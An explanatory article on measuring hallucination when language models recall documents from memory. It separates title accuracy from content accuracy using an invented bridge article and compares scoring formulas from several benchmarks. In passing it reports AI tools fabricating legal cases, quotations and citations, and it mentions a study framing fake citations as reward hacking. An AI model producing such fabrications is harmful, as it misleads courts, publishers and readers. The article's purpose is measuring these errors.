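# Measuring hallucination in document recall: scoring the title and the content separately

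## What is document recall, and how can a correct title come with wrong content?

In document recall, a language model reproduces a document without a copy to consult. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. For example, a user asks for a poem, a section of a statute or the abstract of a scientific paper, with web search off and nothing attached, and the model writes a title and a text. The title can be right while the text is partly or entirely wrong, so judging how far to trust the output requires separate scores for the title and the text.

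### How a model reproduces a text it cannot see

A model acquires this ability in training. Its developers have it guess missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and after each guess they adjust its weights to make the true word slightly more probable. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates the process with a sentence about the birth of President Franklin D. Roosevelt in January 1882, in which his surname is one of the gaps. A model that fills such gaps reliably must store some information about Roosevelt in its weights. Training on all the sentences of an article, and perhaps on many copies of it, can likewise make the model more likely to produce the article's own wording once it is given the opening.

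A model retains an article as probabilities, not as a separate file. Given the title, a particular first sentence is likely, and given that sentence, a particular date is likely. Researchers call this store parametric memory, "parameters" being another word for weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the term for the weights of their text generator, to distinguish them from a searchable index of Wikipedia that the same system could consult. Some recent writing uses the term more broadly, such as the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), which also includes temporary working states that may not outlast a conversation. Only the narrow sense, what training left in the weights, matters for document recall.

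Lawyers have argued about whether such a store contains copies. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and OpenAI replied that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole training set and do not store particular texts. The Regional Court of Munich held in November 2025 that the mechanism was irrelevant because the model consistently reproduced the lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The case has since gone to the Higher Regional Court. In a later case, against the music generator Suno, the Munich court compared a model's processing to JPEG and MP3, formats that save space by discarding detail, as The Freelance reported in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

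Comparing recalled text to an over-compressed photograph works up to a point. The photograph looks blurred, so the viewer can see that detail is missing. Recalled text doesn't show where detail is missing, because when the weights hold no clear record of a date, the model still produces one that looks as precise as a correct date.

Testing parametric memory alone requires closed-book prompting, in which the model receives only the request, with no documents or search. Roberts and colleagues called their version of the task "closed-book question answering" and compared the model to a student who has to memorise the material before the exam. The term's meaning has hardly changed since, and *Memorilla* (2026) still uses it for a model that receives only the query. The restriction matters because a model with search switched on may return a perfect text that it copied from a web page, which is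 no evidence about its memory.

A closed-book request has to identify a particular document, usually by its title. One of GEMA's prompts, for example, asked ChatGPT to reproduce the chorus of the song "Atemlos". Such prompts returned lyrics that were sometimes exact and sometimes slightly modified, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. Titles work for this purpose because most training text puts them directly before the words they name, so the title cues the first sentence, which then cues the second. Designers of recall tests use the same arrangement. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, gave each of their artificial documents a first line such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", with the content underneath.

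When the prompt supplies the title, the test is cued recall, and the model can only get the content wrong. If the prompt instead describes a document without naming it, or asks for everything the model can recall on a subject, the model must also produce the title, so it can get the title, the content, or both wrong.

### One document in four recalled versions

Suppose that a local-history website once carried the following short article, here invented, and that a model met it in training.

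> *A Crossing for Tarnbeck*
>
> The footbridge over the River Ewle opened on 14 May 1931. Maud Hessle designed it with a steel frame, and it is 62 metres long. A flood in 1968 nearly carried away the eastern pier.

The same website has a similar article, *The Ferry Bridge at Colby*, about a bridge further downstream by another designer, Piers Aldous. A user asks the model to recall, closed-book, the title and full text of the article about the footbridge in Tarnbeck. *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* is the target document, the one the model should recall and whose true text the grader has. The title and text can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

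| | Right text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right title** | *A Crossing for Tarnbeck.* The footbridge opened on 14 May 1931. It crosses the River Ewle. Maud Hessle designed it. It has a steel frame and is 62 metres long. A flood in 1968 nearly carried away the eastern pier. | *A Crossing for Tarnbeck.* The footbridge opened on 14 May 1937. It crosses the River Ewle. Piers Aldous designed it. A flood in 1968 nearly carried away the eastern pier. A brass plaque on the west bank lists the workmen. |
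| **Wrong title** | *The Ferry Bridge at Colby.* The footbridge opened on 14 May 1931. It crosses the River Ewle. Maud Hessle designed it. It has a steel frame and is 62 metres long. A flood in 1968 nearly carried away the eastern pier. | *Tarnbeck and Its River.* The footbridge opened in 1954. It crosses the River Ewle. Army engineers built it from timber. It is 40 metres long. A barge struck it in 1971. |

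A reader can usually catch the two versions with wrong titles by looking the titles up. *The Ferry Bridge at Colby* is an article about a different bridge, which the reader will notice within a sentence or two. A search for *Tarnbeck and Its River* finds nothing, because nobody wrote it. When the title is right and the text is wrong, the search finds the correct article, so the reader is more likely to miss the error.

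### What has gone wrong in the text, and what counts

That version differs from the true article in four ways. The opening year is given as 1937 instead of 1931, which is a changed detail. Piers Aldous is a borrowed detail, because the bridge he designed on the Ewle is the one at Colby. The plaque is an invented addition, with no basis in either article. The sentence about the steel frame and the length is missing, which is an omission.

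A grader who has only the Tarnbeck article can see that the designer's name is wrong, but needs the Colby article to tell whether the name was borrowed from it or is an arbitrary error. The distinction is worth making when both articles are available, because a borrowed name suggests that the model has mixed up two similar texts.

Real recalled text contains similar errors. In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained models on very short invented stories and printed some of the faulty recollections beside the originals. In one story, a customer orders a drink three minutes after arriving at a restaurant; the recalled version says two minutes. Another recollection added an October wedding to a story in which a character named Wahoo takes a vacation and buys a house. A third omitted the chemistry grade from a list of school grades and changed an A in physics to a B, so a single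 recalled document can combine an omission with a changed detail. In another case, the model recalled the cities a traveller visited but swapped the days for two of them. The swap made two sentences false, although every name in them came from the story.

Changed details, borrowed details and invented additions are all content errors, meaning statements that the true document contradicts or does not contain. They count as hallucination because the document does not entail them. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is true. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, define a hallucination as output that the source does not entail. For example, if the source is "it is cold and wet", both "it is cold and windy" and "it is not cold and wet" are hallucinations. "It is cold"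 leaves out the wet but is not a hallucination, because the source entails it.

An omission differs from a content error because a reader who gets four correct sentences out of five learns less than the article could have taught, but believes nothing false. Graders should still count omissions, separately from content errors, because a model could otherwise avoid nearly all content errors by recalling one safe sentence per document. Leaving out even a single word can create a new statement, though. If the model drops "nearly" from the last sentence of the Tarnbeck article, the sentence now means that the flood carried the pier away, which is a content error.

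A faithful paraphrase passes the entailment test, so it does not count as hallucination. "Tarnbeck's footbridge, a design by Maud Hessle, dates from May 1931" shares little wording with the article, but everything in it follows from the article, and it makes only the small omission of the exact day. If the model wrote "the engineer Maud Hessle", it would be adding a fact under a strict reading, because the article does not contain that detail, though Hessle may well have been an engineer. The exact words matter in a song, a contract clause or anything in quotation marks, so a paraphrase with no content error can still be a false quotation.

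Recalled content is correct if it matches the document, whether or not it is true of the bridge. If a brass plaque really does stand on the west bank, the model's sentence about it is true but still a content error, because the user asked what the article contains. If the website had the opening date wrong and the model recalls the website's date, the recall is correct. Researchers on automatic summarisation settled on the same rule years ago. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how they came to count as hallucination any passage that the input document does not support, even a factually correct one. *HalluLens* (2025) applies the idea to models working from memory by measuring their output against the training data and treating factual truth as a separate matter.

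### Why readers miss it

A reader can check a title in seconds by typing *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* into a search engine or a library catalogue and seeing that the article appears. Checking the text requires obtaining the article and comparing it with the model's version sentence by sentence, and a reader who already had the article would probably not have asked the model for it. Some sources are behind a paywall or out of print, so the comparison never happens.

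Software also takes longer to check a paper's content than its existence. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool for scientific manuscripts that looks up whether each cited paper exists, then tests whether it supports the claim it is cited for. The first check is a database query. The second requires the full text, which the tool can download for perhaps 30 of the 50 references in a typical paper, and it takes up most of a first run of up to half an hour.

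A successful lookup also makes the text more believable, which is not unreasonable, because a model that correctly names an obscure article has very likely seen it in training. But that is evidence about the title, and the reader extends it to the opening date and the designer, which the lookup did not cover. The wrong version of the Tarnbeck article makes this mistake easier because it has the right river and the right flood, and its errors are details that a local-history article might state as facts.

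Courts see both sorts of failure. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of AI errors in legal filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, and sorts them into fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, where the case is real but the account of it is wrong. Fabricated cases are easier to catch, because the judge or the other side looks for them and finds nothing. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, lists ten fabrications, seven misrepresentations and a false quotation. Some later entries contain no fabricated cases. For *Matter of Matos*, from November 2025, Charlotin lists only three misrepresentations of case law, and the lawyer received a public censure. The database doesn't record whether the tool was searching or working from memory, so it can't show how often parametric memory caused the errors.

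Publishers can miss such errors too. Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book *The Future of Truth* was published with several fabricated and misattributed quotations produced by ChatGPT and Claude, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026).

### The usual measure

Most tests of parametric memory consist of questions rather than requests for a document, and they are scored by answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. *NanoKnow* (2026), for instance, uses closed-book answer accuracy to gauge how much of its training data a model has memorised, and compares it with the model's accuracy when it can read a relevant passage. A question about the Tarnbeck article might be "In which year did a flood threaten the footbridge?" The model that produced the faulty version in the table would answer 1968 and be marked correct.

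Answer accuracy does not measure anything in the recalled document that the question did not cover, which here includes a wrong opening date, a wrong designer and an invented plaque. It also does not measure whether the model recalled the right document, so a correct answer can be based on false recall.

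## How is the hallucination rate defined once the title is right?

A score for the whole document, not just the part a question covers, starts from four counts. Suppose a grader asks a model to recall *N* = 100 target documents closed-book. The model produces *R* = 80 documents, of which *T* = 60 have the title of a target document. Of those 60, *E* = 15 contain at least one content error.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
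|---|---|---|
| Title recall | *T* / *N* | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Title precision | *T* / *R* | 60 / 80 = 75% |
| Content hallucination rate | *E* / *T* | 15 / 60 = 25% |
| Joint success rate | (*T* − *E*) / *N* | 45 / 100 = 45% |

Joint success equals title recall times one minus the content hallucination rate, because *T* cancels:

(*T* / *N*) × (1 − *E* / *T*) = (*T* / *N*) × (*T* − *E*) / *T* = (*T* − *E*) / *N*

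In the example, the chance of a right title (0.60) times the chance of clean text given a right title (0.75) is 0.45, the chance of both. This calculation doesn't require title errors and content errors to be independent, because the 0.75 is measured only on correctly titled documents.

Joint success should be reported with its two factors, because a developer can't tell from the product alone which one changed. If the model's title recall rose to 80% and its content hallucination rate stayed at 25%, joint success would rise to 60%. It would also rise to 60% if title recall stayed the same and every content error disappeared.

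Title precision is not part of the product, but it is the only one of the four measures that falls when the model produces extra documents with wrong titles. The 20 documents with wrong titles don't affect title recall or joint success, because both divide by the number of targets. If the model produced another 500 documents with invented titles, both would stay the same, while title precision would fall from 75% to about 10%. Multiplying title precision by one minus the content hallucination rate gives 56%, the share of the model's output that has both a right title and clean text.

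This definition assumes that each target counts once. If a model recalls *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* twice, the grader needs a rule set in advance, such as scoring only the first version.

### Why the rate covers only correctly titled documents

To find content errors, a grader needs a true document to compare against, and *Tarnbeck and Its River*, the invented title from the earlier example, has none. The grader could mark every sentence under it wrong, but that would only count the title error a second time. A wrong title may also belong to a real document outside the target set, in which case the true text exists but the grader doesn't have it.

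The obvious alternative is to pool the two failures and report the share of recalled documents with any error. In the example, this share is (15 + 20) / 80, or 44%. Here is the example model, A, next to two others that also recall 80 documents.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly titled | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| Correctly titled, with a content error | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Title recall | 60% | 80% | 45% |
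| Content hallucination rate | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Pooled failure rate | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Joint success rate | 45% | 45% | 45% |

All three models have the same pooled rate and joint success rate, but a reader should treat them very differently. Looking up the title is enough to identify every bad document from model C. For model B, every title lookup succeeds, even though 35 of the 80 texts contain errors.

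The closest published parallel to this split is *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tests what models know about people, places and works. It picks an entity at random from the database Wikidata and asks a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of the actor Robin Williams. A filter rejects responses that don't fit a description of the entity, and the three details are checked only in responses that pass. The entity-level hallucination rate is the share of attempted responses that fail the filter, and the fact-level rate is the share of details that are wrong in the responses that pass.

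For GPT-5, the entity-level rate was 8.2% and the fact-level rate was 23.9%. The average entity-level rate fell from 55% in small open models to 12% in the larger proprietary ones, while the fact-level rate fell by about 25 percentage points. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models are good at identifying what to discuss but still struggle with the precise details. A single pooled rate would have shown the improvement but not how much of it came from each level.

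Their two rates only approximate title recall and content hallucination. The prompt names the entity, so the filter tests whether the model recognises a name rather than produces one. The fact-level rate also counts a missing detail as incorrect, so it mixes omissions with content errors.

### What the condition hides

A model that recalls two documents out of 100, both perfectly, has a content hallucination rate of 0% but a joint success rate of 2%. If a model gets no titles right, its content hallucination rate is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors of any kind. The content hallucination rate therefore means little without the title recall rate. Even with both, it covers only the documents whose titles that model got right, which biases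 comparisons between models.

Dividing content errors by all targets instead would reward a model for recalling little, even though it would give every model the same denominator. Model A would score 15 / 100, or 15%. A model that titled only 10 documents correctly and got the text of 9 of them wrong would score 9% and appear safer.

Something like this happens in *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory systems, which are programs that store facts about a user from past conversations as written notes outside the model's weights. One task is to update a stored fact when the user's circumstances change, for example after a promotion. Every system wrongly updated fewer than 2% of the facts that needed updating. Chen and colleagues warn that this low rate doesn't necessarily mean the systems suppress hallucination well, because very few facts reach the update stage.

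Their results allow the error rate to be recalculated over attempted updates only. On the shorter of their two datasets, the system Memobase updated 5.20% of the facts correctly and 0.55% wrongly, and missed the rest. MemOS updated 62.11% correctly and 0.42% wrongly. The two error rates look alike over all facts, but when only attempted updates are counted, Memobase was wrong 9.6% of the time and MemOS 0.7%. This difference is a reason to keep the condition, as long as the share of targets that met it appears next to the result.

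### Documents or sentences

The content hallucination rate counts a document with one wrong sentence the same as a document with five. Suppose each of the 60 correctly titled documents has five sentences, and each of the 15 faulty ones has one wrong sentence. Then the content hallucination rate is 25% (15 of 60 documents), while the sentence-level rate for the same output is 5% (15 of 300 sentences).

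For documents of equal length, the sentence-level rate is the document-level rate times the average share of wrong sentences in a faulty document, here 25% × 1/5 = 5%. The two rates are equal only if every sentence in every faulty document is wrong. The faulty version of *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* is between one wrong sentence in five and all five, with three wrong (the date, the designer and the plaque).

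Researchers have measured the hallucination rate per sentence and per document. In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato and colleagues reported it as a share of recalled sentences. Their later diary study reports "document accuracy", which is one minus a document-level hallucination rate.

A document-level rate tends to rise with length because a longer text has more sentences that could contain an error. If each sentence had a 5% chance of error, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, for a five-sentence document and 64% for a 20-sentence document. Real errors probably cluster, which would weaken the effect, but a document-level rate for short abstracts still shouldn't be compared with one for long articles.

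Clustering can also make equal document-level rates misleading. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports a test of three AI tools on queries about documents they had been given, so it concerns reading, not memory. Four of Gemini's 10 responses and six of ChatGPT's 15 contained a hallucination, a rate of 40% for both. But Gemini's faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each and ChatGPT's 1.5. Averaged over all responses, that is 1.6 hallucinations for Gemini and 0.6 for ChatGPT. Whether the tools look equal therefore depends on whether we count faulty responses or individual hallucinations, though the numbers are rough with so few responses.

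The same gap appears in a much larger sample. Among the stronger models that Robertson and colleagues tested, about 40% of responses had one wrong detail out of three, and another 19% had two or three. So 59% of responses contained a fact-level error, but only between 26% and 32% of the details were wrong, depending on how many of those 19% had all three wrong.

The better unit depends on what the reader will do with the text. Someone who will rely on a whole contract clause needs to know the chance that it contains any error. An editor who will check everything may care more about how many sentences need correcting. From here on, "content hallucination rate" means the document-level figure unless noted otherwise.

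### Whether omissions count

Some published hallucination rates count omissions. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the title and year of a scientific paper and asked for its authors, which amounts to cued recall of a very short text. They defined five rates instead of marking each answer right or wrong, because the average paper had 3.7 authors and a single verdict would penalise a nearly correct list as heavily as a wholly invented one.

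Suppose a paper has four authors and a model names three people, two of them correctly. The hallucination rate for this answer ranges from 33% to 60%, depending on the formula. One of the three names is false, so the rate that counts only fabricated names is 33%. Two of the four true authors are missing, so the rate that counts only omissions is 50%. The main rate adds the false and missing names and divides by the number of distinct names across both lists, which gives 3 / 5, or 60%. The remaining two formulas, which also count both kinds of error, give 50% and 40%.

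If the model's output had listed only the two correct authors, it would have contained nothing false, but the main rate would still be 50%. The study's headline hallucination rates, which exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones, include missing authors.

The choice made little difference to the results of Zhong and colleagues. The rates for fabrication alone and omission alone differed by 0.7 percentage points on average, as expected if models list about as many authors as a paper has. The two rates could differ much more for recalled documents, because a model can stop after two sentences of an article that has 20. Counting the missing 18 as hallucinations would make a short, accurate recollection look like an invented one, so the content hallucination rate leaves omissions out.

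### One name, several denominators

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) observes that researchers have no consensus definition of hallucination and that most papers on it measure a single error rate without separating kinds of error. Two papers that agree on what counts as a wrong answer may still divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. For example, suppose a model is asked 100 plain questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and refuses the other 15.

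In the question-answering part of their test, Chen and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 25%. They count unanswered questions separately, as omissions. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests memory systems for healthcare assistants, divides confident wrong answers by all incorrect responses, including refusals. That gives 25 / 40, or 62.5%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely used closed-book benchmark, has the same denominator as the healthcare test. It contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions state that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model sorts each response into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect responses divided by the number that are incorrect, partially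 correct or not attempted. With no partially correct responses, the example again gives 62.5%.

| Wrong answers divided by | Result | Question it answers | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 25 / 100 = 25% | How often will a question get a wrong answer? | Chen and colleagues |
| Attempted answers | 25 / 85 = 29% | When the model answers, how often is it wrong? | Robertson and colleagues, at the entity level |
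| Everything except correct answers | 25 / 40 = 62.5% | When the model fails to answer correctly, how often does it give a wrong answer? | Wang and colleagues; Jackson and colleagues |

Each of these definitions is valid. Wang and colleagues chose theirs because a medical assistant should abstain when appropriate, and the rate isolates that ability. The systems they tested scored between 60% and 92%, which is poor, but these figures are not the share of all answers that were wrong.

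The denominator can change which system looks better. On the shorter dataset of Chen and colleagues, MemOS answered 15.17% of questions wrongly and left 17.59% unanswered, while Memobase answered 29.97% wrongly and left 34.71% unanswered. By their definition, which divides wrong answers by all questions, Memobase hallucinated about twice as often. The healthcare definition divides wrong answers by only the questions a system failed to answer correctly, and by that measure both systems score 46%.

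Coverage of *AA-Omniscience* shows how easily readers confuse these rates. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter, in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those figures can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is actually the share of wrong answers among the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly interpreted the same 88% as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

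A low rate is just as easy to misread. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. It was much better than Gemini 3 Pro Preview at declining questions it couldn't answer, but leaving partial answers aside, 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 43% for Gemini.

Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. This doesn't entirely solve the problem of the silent model, because a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their original test. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), keeps the same definition of the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, and Claude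 Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so the most accurate model is still not the one that hallucinates least by this measure.

Document recall can produce the same confusion. Suppose that the 100-document test made one request per target, and that the model declined the 20 requests for which it produced nothing. Of the documents it did produce, 20 had the wrong title and 15 had the right title but wrong content. Dividing these 35 faulty documents by all 100 requests gives a hallucination rate of 35%. Dividing them by the 55 requests that didn't produce both the right title and the right content gives 64%. Neither figure separates title errors from content errors, so a reader can't use it to recover the 25% rate of wrong content among documents with the right title. A study that reports *N*, *R*, *T*, *E* and the number of refusals lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

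## How does a grader decide that a title matches and that the content is wrong?

The counts *T* and *E* depend on the grader as well as the model. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. It splits the output into documents, matches each title to a target, aligns the recalled text with the true text, labels each statement, and records omissions separately. A mistake at any of these steps can change the content hallucination rate.

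### Splitting the output

Splitting the output into documents is easy when each request asks for one document with its title on the first line. It is harder when the model lists everything it recalls on a subject, because a heading inside an article can look like the title of a new one. A grader that makes this mistake counts an extra document with a wrong title and cuts the real one short, which adds omissions.

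Faults like this can be much larger than the effect under study. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected an earlier audit that classed 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers as phantoms. The corrected fabrication rate was 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original software read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the text after them and fragments of tables looked like references. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. The software also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. A grader of recalled documents should therefore have a separate category for output that it can't split into title and content, instead of counting that output as a title error.

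### Matching titles

The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts a title only if every character matches the target. It rejects "A crossing for Tarnbeck" because of the lowercase *c*. A normalised match ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and often allows a few wrong characters. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), a toolkit for finding invented citations, uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It requires a similarity of at least 0.9, so about one character in ten may differ.

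Character similarity is a poor guide to meaning. "A Crossing for Farnbeck" would be about another village, but it differs from the target in only one of 23 characters and passes with a similarity of 0.96. "A Crossing at Tarnbeck" is obviously an attempt at the right title, but it fails with 0.87. To prevent false matches like the first, İlter also requires every substantive word in one title to have a close counterpart in the other, though "Farnbeck" might still pass.

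In a judged match, a person or a language model reads both titles and decides whether they identify the same document. This should get both Tarnbeck examples right, but it is slower and adds the judge's errors. A sensible compromise is to let software accept the clear matches and send the near misses to a judge. İlter's software settled 93% of the references, and most of the rest went to manual review.

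The choice of rule determines which documents enter the conditional rate. Model A from the earlier example recalled 80 documents. Sixty had the right title, and 15 of those 60 had a content error. Suppose a loose rule also accepts 10 of the 20 wrongly titled documents, each as a different target. Their text belongs to other articles, so all 10 fail the content check. Suppose a strict rule instead rejects 10 of the 60 right titles over small wording slips, and six of those 10 documents have content errors.

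| Title rule | Accepted titles | With a content error | Title recall | Content hallucination rate | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 9 | 50% | 18% | 41% |
| Correct | 60 | 15 | 60% | 25% | 45% |
| Loose | 70 | 25 | 70% | 36% | 45% |

The loose rule counts title errors as content errors, so the model looks better at titles and worse at text. Joint success doesn't show the problem, because none of the documents this rule adds is clean. The strict rule makes the text look better than it is, and it lowers joint success by discarding four clean documents.

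### When is it the same document?

Even a careful judge needs a rule for partly wrong descriptions, and published rules differ. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation with the right authors and venue but a paraphrased title as hallucinated unless an exact or canonical title match exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) requires at least two key attributes to be wrong when a similar paper exists, so the same citation is not counted as hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is also lenient and accepts a reference with missing authors or no venue if the rest is correct and a reader can identify the work.

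Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counted a citation as real if it still identified one real work. A citation to a real work therefore counts as real even if the year or venue is wrong or an author's name is garbled. A real title paired with a different real work's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists. A dead link is a minor error if the rest of the citation is clear, but a working link to a different paper makes the citation fabricated. Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. Twelve versions of open models then answered 900 questions under four prompts and produced 40,840 citations.

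Such mixtures are common among the fabrications that pass simple checks. Nine of the 13 that İlter found combined parts of real publications. One cited the paper Self-Refine with its correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Some graders compare authors automatically. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) requires the first author's surname to match exactly and the title to be at least 90% similar. In İlter's audit, however, automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine mixtures. It missed the other seven, often because the altered title no longer led to the real work.

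Naboulsi's rule suits citations, where the grader has only the description to check. With recalled documents, a grader could reasonably accept the right title and record a wrong author as a content error. Either choice is defensible if the grader makes it before seeing the results.

### Why the automatic verifier failed

Naboulsi's pipeline first looked up each citation in five databases of papers and court cases. Naboulsi labelled a sample of 50 citations without seeing the software's results, which matched the labels only 46% of the time. The software couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one that its databases don't cover, and it couldn't assess whether a real work supported the claim attached to it.

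Naboulsi then added a language model with web search to judge the citations that the verifier had not confirmed. Agreement rose to 96%, but 88% of the sample was real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have agreed on only four fewer citations. A second sample of 150 was a better test because it contained more fabrications. The pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations in that sample, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated were in fact fabricated.

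The second check also found fabricated citations that had been counted as real. The judge had never checked citations that the verifier confirmed, and eight of the 20 such citations in the sample were fabricated. Naboulsi then sent 6,852 confirmed citations to the judge, which rejected 27%. Among answers with at least one citation, the share containing a fabrication rose from 51% to 56%. All the human labels came from Naboulsi, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

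Large studies can sometimes avoid judging individual citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of references to a database. It treated the stable share of unmatched references before late 2022 as the matcher's error rate and counted only the later excess over that rate as hallucination. This method can measure a trend across a literature, but it can't identify which references are fake, so it can't select the documents for a conditional rate.

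Document recall avoids part of the problem because the grader has the complete list of targets. But a title that isn't on the list may still be real, so the grader shouldn't report it as invented.

### Labelling the statements

Once a title matches, the grader pairs each recalled statement with the part of the true document that deals with the same point. The faulty version of *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* gives these results:

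| Recalled text | True article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Opened on 14 May 1937 | Opened on 14 May 1931 | Contradicted |
| Crosses the River Ewle | Crosses the River Ewle | Supported |
| Piers Aldous designed it | Maud Hessle designed it | Contradicted |
| A flood in 1968 nearly carried away the eastern pier | The same | Supported |
| A brass plaque lists the workmen | Nothing | Absent from the source |
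| Nothing | Steel frame | Omission |
| Nothing | 62 metres long | Omission |

The document adds one to *E*, and its two omissions go into a separate count.

It can be hard to tell "contradicted" from "absent". Two people can design a bridge, so a pedantic grader might label Aldous "absent" rather than "contradicted". For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked trained students to mark errors in 600 model responses, using one group of labels for contradictions and another for claims that nobody could verify. Agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. The content hallucination rate requires only the first, easier decision, because "contradicted" and "absent" both count as content errors.

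### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match works for text when the true document allows only one wording. Prato and colleagues wrote their invented stories by filling fixed templates with a name, an activity and a day, and they trained the models on 1,800 sample answers that began by reciting a story. Because the models had learned the expected format, any departure from the true sentence was probably a real error. On ordinary prose, exact match would mark every paraphrase as a hallucination.

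Their sentence-level rate also can't detect omissions. Suppose Tom went fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing on Saturday. If a model recalls only the two fishing trips, none of its sentences is wrong. Prato and colleagues could catch the missing hike only because they separately required the whole answer to match.

Word-overlap scores tolerate some rewording. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of each text that this sequence covers. The Tarnbeck article has 35 words. If a model copies it except for writing 1937 instead of 1931, 34 words still match and the score is 0.97. If the model also writes Piers Aldous instead of Maud Hessle, the score is still 0.91.

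The faulty version in the table scores 0.51, despite its invented plaque. The accurate paraphrase "Tarnbeck's footbridge, a design by Maud Hessle, dates from May 1931" scores 0.13, partly because it omits details but also because only three of its 11 words fall in the shared sequence. Studies of hallucination have often used a cut-off of 0.3, which would pass the faulty version and reject the paraphrase.

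*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with human verdicts on 200 short answers to factual questions. People agreed with only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked wrong, compared with 74% of those a language model judge marked wrong. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. Short answers also mostly reveal one kind of grading error, marking correct answers wrong. With long documents, missed errors are the bigger danger, because a grader can miss one wrong year among hundreds of matching words.

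### Checking one claim at a time

Claim splitting avoids this dilution by breaking a text into short statements and checking each separately. Many current methods build on FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which splits text into "atomic facts" containing one piece of information each. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes the methods that followed. SAFE, from 2024, extended the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites vague references, so that "it" might become "the Tarnbeck footbridge", and drops claims that seem irrelevant. VeriScore's developers objected, also in 2024, that dropping these claims discarded many worth checking. Their method extracts only verifiable claims and reads the surrounding sentences for context.

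The 2025 methods mostly tried to make splitting more efficient or improve the claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two that it used for comparison. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks and skips some searches when its confidence is already high, and VeriFact adds missing context to claims. Another method, DyDecomp, used reinforcement learning to adjust the size of the claims. DyDecomp's developers found that the best size depends on the verifier, according to *CREDENCE* (2026), which adds a step for repairing badly split claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the splitter to suit a particular verifier, which improved a standard fact-checking score by up to 6.24 points.

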